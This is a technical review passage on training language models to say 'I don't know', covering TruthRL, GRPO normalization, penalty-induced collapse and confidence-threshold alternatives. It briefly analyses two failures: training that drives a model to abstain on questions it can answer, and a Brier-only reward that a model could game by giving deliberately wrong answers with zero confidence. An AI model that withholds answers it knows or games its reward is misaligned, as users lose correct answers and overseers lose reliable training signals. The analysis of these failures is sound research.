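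A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, so *Alignment for Honesty* sampled ten for each question. Its simplest method labels a question unknown if all ten answers are wrong. Another makes a training example from each of the ten answers, replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". The table gives percentages for TriviaQA. The first column covers questions that the model got wrong or declined both before and after training, and the second covers questions the model got right before training.

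| Method | Abstained on questions it could not answer | Abstained on questions it used to get right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| "I don't know" if all ten answers are wrong | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| One example per sampled answer | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

The last method also correctly abstained on 86% of questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have learned about. But on ordinary search queries, it withheld 24% of the answers that the original model had got right.

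Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, were much stricter and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. Fine-tuning on these labels made Llama 2 Chat 7B too cautious. They reduced the problem with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one more probable relative to the other. They trained the model to prefer a right answer to "I don't know" on known questions, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer on unknown ones. At best, the model answered a known question correctly or abstained on an unknown one in 79% of cases.

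That figure depends on how questions are labeled, however. A question the model gets right nine times out of ten is labeled unknown, so abstaining on it counts as a success.

Each labelling rule implies a confidence threshold, even though the trained model has none to adjust. Requiring one right answer in ten corresponds roughly to a threshold of 10%, or an error penalty of 0.11. Requiring ten out of ten corresponds to a threshold of 100%, which no finite penalty justifies. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets all ten samples right only 35% of the time, so the ten-out-of-ten rule usually labels that question unknown.

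Changing the threshold means relabelling the data and training again. Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid this by combining the labels for all ten possible thresholds and stating a confidence level before each question. The user can then make the model more or less cautious by changing the confidence level in the prompt.

### Why the labels go stale

The labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. Training changes which questions it gets right, so some labels become wrong while the model is still learning from them. It may learn to recall a fact more reliably, which makes the label "I don't know" wrong, or it may forget something it used to know.

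A label can also become wrong without any training if the system supplies web pages with the question, because the model can then answer some questions that it could not answer from memory. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that such pages raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 40% to 49% on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A new version of the model needs new labels for the same reason it needs a new calibration.

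Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of fixed labels. The model generates replies to a question, a judge gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make replies with higher rewards more probable. Since the replies come from the current model, the training signal changes as the model changes.

### Rewards with three values

The reward for an abstention has to differ from the reward for an error. A common two-valued scheme gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as an invented fact. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's probability of being right is above 50%.

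TruthRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that samples a group of replies to the same question and compares them with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. With groups of four, the two schemes give:

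| Replies in the group | Two values: "I don't know" | Two values: wrong answer | Three values: "I don't know" | Three values: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 right, 1 abstention | −1.73 | – | −1.73 | – |

In the first group, the two-valued reward does not favor abstaining over answering wrongly. In the second, it discourages the abstention as strongly as the errors. The three-valued reward encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when the reverse is true. Training can therefore make "I don't know" more or less likely, depending on how well the model currently answers the question.

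Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and had a larger language model judge the answers. The table below shows the CRAG results for Llama-3.1-8B with up to 50 web pages per question. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 47 | 5.3 |
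| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 49 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 41 | 15.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, two values | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 40 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, three values | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 26 | 37.2 |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions. The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but halved the errors. It also produced more right answers than the untrained model, so its advantage came partly from better answers.

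Wei and colleagues call the third row R-Tuning, but their version differs from the 2023 method. They sampled 256 answers per question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was right. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time would have a 92% chance of keeping its reference answer, so "I don't know" became the label only for questions the model almost never got right. Even so, training on these fixed labels taught the model to abstain on a different kind of question. It abstained on 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, although the original model had solved 83% of them. The model trained with three-valued rewards solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

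To test stale labels more directly, Wei and colleagues changed the three-valued reward to give +1 for abstaining on questions from their fixed list of unknowns. The average score over four datasets fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the list going out of date as the model changed. They also trained on preference pairs, rebuilding them from the new model after each round. The CRAG score was 6.8 with the original pairs and 28.0 after three rounds with rebuilt pairs, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth. Updating the labels seems to help, but it doesn't make training stable by itself.

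The evidence for giving abstentions a reward of 0 is weaker than it looks. Wei and colleagues also tried −0.5 and +0.5, which imply confidence thresholds of 25% and 75%. Those models scored 30.8 and 34.7, below the 37.2 of the model trained with 0. But the score also counts an abstention as 0, so one would expect the matching reward to win. If an abstention is instead worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The experiment therefore shows that training should use the payoffs that will apply when the model is deployed, which may differ from TruthRL's.

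Training also depends heavily on how answers are judged. When a simple rule judged them instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. The rule presumably rejected many right answers because of their wording, so answering earned less reward on average than abstaining.

### How a penalty can teach a model to answer nothing

A harsh penalty might cause a similar failure even with a perfect judge. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action* that an error penalty can be right for a rational agent, which chooses the best policy directly, and still ruin a model that has to reach that policy by gradient steps. The gradient is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise the reward fastest, and its size determines how far each training step moves them.

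Suppose the model computes a number v for each question and answers with probability

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

If its answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ points on average, and abstaining earns 0. The expected reward is s × m. Its slope, which tells training how to change v, is

s(1 − s) × m

The slope has the right sign, since m is positive exactly when the model should answer under Chow's rule. But the factor s(1 − s) shrinks as answering becomes rare. It is about 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time, 0.01 at 1% and 0.0001 at 0.01%.

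Developers usually add a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. It is a penalty of strength β on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the old ones. One might expect this pull to grow as the model moves further away. For the choice between answering and abstaining, however, the combined slope is

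s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original value of v. The distance v − v₀ does grow, but the same shrinking factor multiplies it. So the reward gradient and the pull towards the original model fade together.

The total penalty for abandoning the original behaviour is also small. If the original model answered 88% of the time, always abstaining gives a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.001, the strength used in TruthRL, the resulting penalty is 0.002 points, while the penalty for one wrong answer may be several points. Developers don't normally use the divergence in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one, which would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero.

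None of this would matter much if each question had its own v, because training would adjust each one separately and the model would end up following Chow's rule almost exactly. In a real model, questions share parameters, so training on one question also changes v for others.

Che and colleagues simulated a model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, with λ set to 4.5, which gives a threshold of 82%. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one, so a rational agent that can tell them apart answers only the easy ones. But during training, the hard questions lower the shared part of v much more than the easy ones raise it. The chance of answering falls on all questions, and the gradients are tiny by the time the model could learn to separate the two kinds.

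In the simulation with a strong signal of which questions were easy, the best policy answered 47% of questions, but after 10,000 training steps the model answered none. An engineer watching the average reward might miss the problem, because the reward rises throughout training. It starts below zero because the model loses points by answering, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time.

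### How group normalization changes the threshold

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, creates a separate problem when answers are rare, because it can cancel the effect of the penalty λ. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, with λ = 4.5. The rewards are seven zeros and −4.5, with a mean of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is (−4.5 + 0.56)/1.49 = −2.65. A right answer would have earned +1, giving a mean of 0.125, a standard deviation of 0.33 and an advantage of +2.65, which is the same size as the wrong answer's.

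The penalty of 4.5 has disappeared. In general, one reward r among G − 1 zeros has an advantage of

+√(G − 1) if r is positive, and −√(G − 1) if r is negative

whatever its size. The average push towards answering is then proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above 0.5. So the learned threshold moves from 0.82 to 0.5, as if the error penalty were 1. The model now learns to answer questions on which it has, say, a 70% chance of being right, although each such answer loses 0.65 points on average under the intended scheme.

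This happens only when the model answers a question less often than about once per group. If it answers more often, groups contain several answers and the size of the penalty matters again. For questions with q between 0.5 and 0.82, the two effects push in opposite directions, and the answer rate settles at around 1/G, so it depends on the group size, which engineers normally choose for other reasons. Estimators that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keep the original penalty, but they do not prevent the broader collapse.

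### When the proof applies

Che and colleagues' proof needs three main conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the systems they analyse:

- Answering everything must lose points on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ).
- During training, the model must choose between answering and abstaining as separate actions.
- The questions must share a bounded readout. This means that a signal with a limited range, combined with settings common to all questions, determines the choice.

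A model can easily lose points on average when the penalty is high. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 46 on AA-Omniscience, which has a penalty of 1, would be about −31 at a penalty of 4.5. The shared bounded readout is the more doubtful assumption. Che and colleagues extend parts of their theory to whole generated replies, but only if separate parameters produce the answers and the abstentions. They state that this extension does not cover an ordinary Transformer, the design behind most language models. An ordinary Transformer uses the same parameters for both and has no single setting that raises or lowers the chance of answering across all questions.

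They therefore tested real Transformers, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, on short factual questions. The model had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "abstain", so the researchers could directly read the probability of answering. They chose the training questions so that answering all of them would lose points. They then tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer well.

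In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering these questions fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control where the only change was removing the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1. This is strong evidence that training on the hard questions suppressed answers to the easy ones.

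The collapse can be temporary. In the only run of the larger model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The theory predicts such a recovery, but also predicts that it can take an extremely long time.

TruthRL shows that training with a three-valued reward doesn't always collapse to total abstention. Che and colleagues point out that it uses λ = 1, so group normalization leaves its threshold at 50%, and that supplying web pages or selecting questions may give answering a positive average reward. This explains the Llama results with web pages, where right answers outnumbered wrong ones before training. It explains Qwen2.5-7B without web pages less well, because that model started with 31% right and 48% wrong on CRAG, so answering probably lost points in training too. Yet it ended with 25% right and 9% wrong, a positive score that total abstention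 could not produce.

A negative average score is therefore probably not enough to cause a collapse in practice. Che and colleagues' models had to choose at the first token, which may have made it easier for them to generalize one lesson to every question, whereas the models in TruthRL reasoned in text before abstaining. Che and colleagues did not test abstentions in free text, and both of their models belong to one family. Their experiments show that the failure can happen in a Transformer, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

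### Training a confidence score instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and a program applies a threshold to that confidence only when the system is in use. This again separates the answer, the score and the decision to abstain, as in a classical selective predictor.

The training reward has to make honest confidence worthwhile. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring a stated probability that gives the best expected score to the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected penalty is

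q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on c, so the expected penalty is lowest when c = q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper rule. With that penalty, the best report for the same answer is 1, because raising c lowers the expected penalty whenever q is above 0.5.

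The gradient of the Brier score doesn't vanish when the model reports low confidence. If the reported confidence c is near 0 and the true probability is 0.7, the gradient pushes c up strongly. Properness alone doesn't guarantee this. When Che and colleagues made the score constant for reports below the threshold, it remained proper but not strictly proper. The
 change created a new region without a gradient, and the learned confidence drifted to the threshold instead of settling at the true value.

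Training on the Brier score alone can also reward a model for giving worse answers. If the model honestly reports its probability q of being right, its expected penalty is q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for an answer that is right 30% of the time and 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. On hard questions, the model could therefore improve its score by giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them. To prevent this, the reward also needs a term for correctness.

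Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already combined the two. Their reward, in the form that Wei and colleagues give, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. With honest confidence its expected value is

q − q(1 − q) = q²

This always increases with q, so the model gains by being right more often and by reporting its confidence accurately. The experiments examine accuracy and calibration on the training task and on other question-answering tasks.

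Damani and colleagues point out that not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier term. The logarithmic score, which is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper. But with this score, an answer that is right 60% of the time and stated with 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being right. Their guarantee extends to suitable proper rules whose scores are bounded.

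The reward q² has slope 2q, which is zero at q = 0, so a model that is always wrong and reports no confidence gets almost no training signal to improve. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term, and they used a weight of 2 in their experiments. In the simulation where penalty training ended with the model answering no questions, a model trained with their method answered 44% of questions and earned 97% of the best possible score.

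Before training, the smaller Qwen model answered 47% of the questions that it got right more than 90% of the time, so it was withholding good answers because its confidence estimates were poor. During training, this coverage rose to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run of the larger model, coverage reached 98%. The confidence estimates came from a small probe on the model's hidden states, and this work did not test whether a model can learn to write equally useful confidence figures in its replies.

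Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. This applies to a system that shows users every answer with a confidence score. An operator can instead set a threshold at deployment to withhold low-confidence answers, and can apply a higher error penalty by raising the threshold, without retraining the model.

### What developers have published

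Meta has published one method, TruthRL, in detail. Twelve of the fifteen researchers behind it work at Meta, and the paper gives the reward, the training settings and a link to the code. It does not state whether any Meta product uses the method. OpenAI's public guidance for its models does not specify the size of the error penalty.

Neither document explains how a released assistant learned to abstain. To work that out, an outsider would need to know at least the reward for abstaining and the mix of training questions, because the same penalty can lead a model to answer selectively when trained on one mix and to abstain on almost every question when trained on another.

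## Learned abstention compared with a confidence threshold

Che and colleagues would leave the decision to abstain to a threshold outside the model, which raises the question of what a system gains by learning to abstain. Classifier researchers debated this question years before language models were trained to say "I don't know".

### Why a threshold on the classifier's own score can fail

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives a theoretical argument for learning when to abstain. Its method trains two functions together, a predictor that assigns one of two labels and a rejector that determines whether to output that label. Training aims to minimize Chow's average loss, which counts an error as 1 and a rejection as d.

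If the predictor could be any function, the best rejector would apply Chow's threshold. But real classifiers come from a limited family, such as straight lines, and their scores can be misleading. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is always "yes" above 0.6 and always "no" between 0.3 and 0.6, but below 0.3 the two labels are equally likely. The classifier must answer "yes" above a single cutoff and "no" below it. The best cutoff is 0.6, which misclassifies 15% of inputs.

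The natural confidence score for this classifier is the distance from the cutoff, but most of the coin-toss inputs are farther from the cutoff than any of the other inputs. If the system answers only when the distance is at least 0.3, it keeps the inputs below 0.3 and above 0.9, and its error rate rises from 15% to 37.5%. A separate rejector can learn to reject everything below 0.3, which leaves 70% of the inputs and no errors.

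The fault here lies in the score, not in the use of a threshold. A calibrator that saw the input could learn to give low confidence to inputs below 0.3 without any change to the classifier. Training the classifier and the rejection rule together has a further advantage, because the option to reject can change which classifier is best. For example, one classifier might be wrong 30% of the time on half of the inputs and always right on the rest, while another is wrong 80% of the time on a quarter of the inputs and always right on the rest. Without rejection, the first is better, with 15% errors against 20%. If each rejection carries a penalty of 0.2 and the system can recognize the difficult inputs, rejecting them gives an average penalty of 0.10 with the first classifier and 0.05 with the second. A developer who chose the classifier before considering rejection would therefore choose the first,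 even though the second is better when rejection is allowed.

Cortes and colleagues tested their joint training method on seven small datasets against a method that trains a classifier for use with a threshold on its own score. With d = 0.25, joint training had the lower average loss on six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five.

However, the two methods often rejected very different shares of the inputs. On a diabetes dataset, joint training rejected 70% of cases and got 4.3% of the rest wrong, while the threshold method rejected 5.5% and got 22.7% wrong. Raising the threshold until that method also rejected 70% lowered its error rate to 11.2%. More than half of joint training's apparent advantage on this dataset therefore came from rejecting more cases.

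At least one figure in this comparison must be wrong. On another dataset, the threshold method's reported error rate rises from 8.1% to 34.9% when the share of rejected inputs rises from 13.6% to 17.2%. Even if the method had classified all the additional rejected inputs correctly, rejecting them would have raised the error rate to only about 8.5%.

### Networks that learn to reject

Two methods from 2019 brought learned rejection to deep image classifiers. In SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, the network has three outputs on top of a shared body. One predicts the label, another gives a selection score between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary output also predicts the label but serves only during training. For a target coverage c, training minimizes

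α × [selective risk + λ × max(0, c − coverage)²] + (1 − α) × auxiliary loss

The selection scores act as weights in the selective risk, so training can focus on the inputs the network will answer. The squared term penalizes the network for answering too few inputs, and the engineer sets the strength of this penalty, λ. The auxiliary loss covers all inputs, which stops the shared body from fitting only the accepted ones. The weight α balances the auxiliary loss against the other two terms. Because the target coverage c appears in the formula, each target requires training a new network.

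Deep Gamblers, by Liu and colleagues, adds an output for abstaining and treats the network's outputs as bets. The network divides one unit of money among the classes and a reserve. A bet on the right class pays back o times the stake, the reserve comes back unchanged, and bets on other classes are lost. Training minimizes

−log(s_y + s₀/o)

where s_y is the bet on the right class and s₀ is the reserve. A lower payoff o makes the reserve more attractive.

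With two classes, the best reserve is (1 − p)/(1 − 1/o), capped at 1, where p is the probability of the likelier class. At o = 1.25, this means keeping half the money when p is 0.9 and all of it when p is 0.8 or less. Up to that cap, the ideal reserve is proportional to the probability of error, so a threshold on it makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. In theory, then, the reserve adds no information to a perfect posterior probability, and any advantage of Deep Gamblers must come from how real networks learn.

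### A better classifier underneath

In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested why methods that learn to abstain had beaten ordinary networks. They trained networks with the special losses, then ignored the rejection output and applied a threshold to the same network's maximum softmax probability. This worked better than the learned rejection. They concluded that the advantage came from training, which produced better classifiers, and not from the rejection mechanism. They recommend keeping the training loss if it helps and discarding the learned rejection mechanism.

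In 2024 Pugnana and colleagues ran a much wider comparison of 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They set each method to accept between 70% and 99% of the inputs. To make easy and hard datasets comparable, they divided each method's error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common class on the same accepted inputs. The table gives this relative error for three methods on two-class datasets.

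| Method | Relative error at 99% coverage | Relative error at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, one network | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Maximum softmax probability, averaged over ten networks | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The average over ten networks ranked first at every coverage, on both two-class and multiclass datasets, but many other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. It also takes about ten times as much training as a single network. Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet were each significantly worse than the leading methods in at least one setting.

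At 99% coverage a system rejects almost nothing, so Deep Gamblers' high relative error there must mostly reflect a weaker classifier. Evidently, training with a rejection loss does not always improve the predicted labels. The results at 70% coverage are harder to interpret. If a method rejects mostly the rarer class, always guessing the common class becomes more accurate on the remaining examples, which raises the method's relative error.

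Such uneven rejection was common. On seven datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples, SelectiveNet at 70% coverage cut that class's share to just over a third of its original level. Eleven of the 18 methods cut it by more than half, and only two, both designed to preserve the ranking of the two classes, kept the proportions roughly the same.

Learning to reject did not protect against strange inputs either. When Pugnana and colleagues gave the image classifiers pictures of random pixels, no method rejected all of them on every dataset. Even the method that rejected the most, which measures the entropy of the ten networks' outputs, accepted 22% on average. The benchmark contained no text and used a single network design for each dataset.

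A poor confidence score can make thresholding look worse than it is. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) shows that replacing a trained classifier's confidence score, without retraining the classifier, can considerably improve the choice of which answers to give. A learned abstention method that beats a threshold on one score may therefore lose to a threshold on a better score.

### Matched coverage

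Comparisons between language models are harder, because training a model to abstain also fixes how often it answers. Of the two hypothetical models from the beginning, one answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. Their coverage differs so much that no single score can show which abstains better.

Zhang and colleagues point out that every such score assigns a value to abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error. The share of wrong answers counts it as a success, so even abstaining at random improves the score. TruthRL's measure, right answers minus wrong ones, puts an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. The second model scores higher on that measure, 64 points to 4.9, but only because it answers more questions.

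Evaluators can compare a model trained to abstain with one that uses a confidence threshold by measuring selective risk at matched coverage. They count how many questions the abstention-trained model answers, take the same number of the thresholded model's most confident answers, and compare the error rates. Because coverage is equal, they don't have to decide how to score an abstention.

### Answering better or choosing better

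At equal coverage, one system can have a lower risk than another because it can answer more questions correctly or because it is better at withholding wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects by following each question from the starting model to the final system.

Suppose the starting model answers all N questions and gets a share r₀ of them wrong. An abstention method then brings coverage down to c. It may correct some wrong answers, spoil some right ones and withhold others, so

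remaining errors = r₀N − (corrected − spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

The final system releases cN answers. Dividing by that number gives

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

A, or answering ability, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of answers released. D, or distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong, also called rejection precision.

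For example, a model might get 40 of 100 questions wrong before any abstention training. If a confidence threshold withholds 30 of its answers, including 24 wrong ones, 16 errors remain in 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. Abstention training might also lead the model to decline 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong, while correcting five of its other answers and spoiling one. That leaves 12 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 17.1%. Rejection precision is 80% in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from better answers to the remaining questions.

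Real models behaved much like this. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with TruthRL's three-valued reward, separately for each of three sets of short factual questions. They compared each result with a threshold on the starting model's answers:

| Method | Average rejection precision |
|---|---|
| Threshold on average token log-probability | 59.5% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 74.8% |
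| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL was much better than log-probability at determining when to abstain, but no better than semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning between sampled answers. TruthRL still had a lower average risk than semantic entropy, 26.9% against 31.3%, because its net corrections came to 5.1% of the released answers.

Nearly equal averages can hide differences in rejection precision that matter at low coverage, because the risk formula multiplies rejection precision by (1 − c)/c, which is 0.43 at 70% coverage but 4 at 20%. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B answered only 20% of the questions. Semantic entropy's rejection precision was one percentage point higher than TruthRL's, which lowered its risk by about four points. That outweighed TruthRL's better answers, so the semantic entropy threshold had the lower risk, 28.5% compared with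 31.5%.

The split is exact arithmetic, but it scores every abstention by the answer the starting model would have given. Training may have taught the model the answer to a question that it still declines. This counts as a good abstention in the formula, although the user has missed out on a right answer. TruthRL's rejection precision may therefore somewhat overstate the quality of its abstentions, and nobody can check this directly because the trained model doesn't answer those questions.

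### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If abstention training helps because it improves the model's answers, a developer could train for better answers alone. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The developer trains the model with the two-valued reward, so it learns to answer every question, and then releases only the answers whose confidence score is above a threshold.

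The experiment compared TAPS with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of an abstention during training. The table shows selective risk at matched coverage, averaged over the three models and three datasets. Both threshold columns use a probe on the model's hidden states.

| Method that sets the coverage | Its own risk | Threshold on starting model | Threshold on accuracy-trained model (TAPS) |
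|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a confidence threshold applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL was more competitive, but TAPS with a probe had a mean risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's three versions and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

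That narrow win depends on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three. TAPS won all nine comparisons with that model, by an average of 5.1 points. With the other two models it won eight of 18, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons also overlap, because the same nine accuracy-trained models are compared with all three versions of TruthRL. The results suggest that the two methods are about equally good at a fixed coverage, though TAPS may have an advantage on reasoning models.

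Accuracy training can damage a model's own confidence signals. At the same coverage as R-Tuning on Natural Questions, accuracy training raised Llama-3.1-8B's risk from 32.1% to 34.8% when the score was semantic entropy. When the score came from a probe, risk fell from 31.5% to 28.3%. A new probe was fitted to the trained model, so the score could adapt to the changes. A developer who uses a probe this way has to refit it after every round of training.

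TAPS has a clearer advantage in controlling coverage, because its operator only has to move the threshold. TruthRL has to be retrained with a different reward for abstaining, and even that had little effect. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, yet coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage should have fallen as the reward rose, but it increased from 38% to 43% to 46%.

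In another test, coverage stayed near 100% when an abstention earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, but dropped abruptly when an abstention earned −0.9. Group normalization probably explains much of this, because if all the other answers in a group are wrong, a single abstention gets the same advantage whether it earns −0.9 or 0.

Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains lets the operator withhold more answers but not recover those the model never gave. But this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, so learned abstention and a confidence score can be used together.

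### Learning the confidence score

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches in a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-14B. One approach used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to abstain. The other left the model's answers unchanged and trained a selector, an adapted copy of the same model, to predict whether each answer was right. The selector was trained on the original model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with four answers per question.

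Terven and colleagues tested confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. At a threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ and an abstention scores 0. This rule leads to the same decisions as the exam scoring described earlier. The table averages coverage and score over both thresholds and pools the errors.

| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
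|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came from the 85% threshold, where P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers and the selector released 21%. The comparison is fairer at the 65% threshold, where the two systems answered almost the same share of questions (40% and 41%). The selector's risk there was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for P(True).

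The improvement came from a better score rather than from more labels. When the researchers used the selector's training labels only to recalibrate P(True), the results hardly changed. The selector also ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. But it is still a confidence score with a threshold, so its success supports learning to judge answers, and we can conclude little from it about whether the answering model should decide when to abstain.

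The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues ran four versions three times each to test whether larger groups, more varied thresholds or a penalty that follows the stated threshold would help. All three changes raised the average score, but the direction of the effect varied between runs and every confidence interval included zero.

One difficulty is that when all the sampled replies to a question are answers, a higher penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The model can learn directly from the penalty only when a group contains both answers and abstentions. Each run also used just 504 questions, too few to rule out success with more training.

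None of the systems in the table earned a positive score on NQ-Open, a set of search queries that the selector had not trained on. At the 65% threshold, 46% of the selector's answers were wrong, and any error rate above 35% gives a negative score. Its AUROC was still well above that of P(True), at 0.79 against 0.65. The change of dataset hurt the selector's calibration more than its ranking of answers, so a threshold set on TriviaQA let too many wrong answers through.

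Strict marking made this failure look somewhat worse, because an answer counted as right only if it exactly matched a listed one. One reviewer, working from labels that ChatGPT proposed, checked 150 replies and found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. Correcting those marks raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from always abstaining. On TriviaQA, the selector's advantage over P(True) stayed almost the same.

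### Where learned abstention could still have an advantage

The practical argument for abstention training is that the finished model can say "I don't know" without a second component, so it works in any program that can display its text. Semantic entropy, as Zhang and colleagues computed it, requires generating ten extra answers per question, a probe needs access to hidden states, and Terven and colleagues' selector adds a scoring step after every answer.

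A second argument for learned abstention is that it can apply to part of a long answer, whereas a threshold on the whole reply can only release or withhold all of it. Suppose a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 60%, so a system with an 80% threshold would withhold the reply, even though an average of 9.5 claims would be true. A model that had learned to abstain could leave out a low-confidence claim or mark it as uncertain. In a conversation, it could ask a question instead.

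Neither language-model study tested this possibility; in both, the systems either gave one short answer or declined. A developer could also split a long reply into claims and apply a threshold to each, but this would add components and more places for errors. Zhang and colleagues note that they have yet to try settings such as answering from retrieved documents and agent tasks, which require a series of actions.

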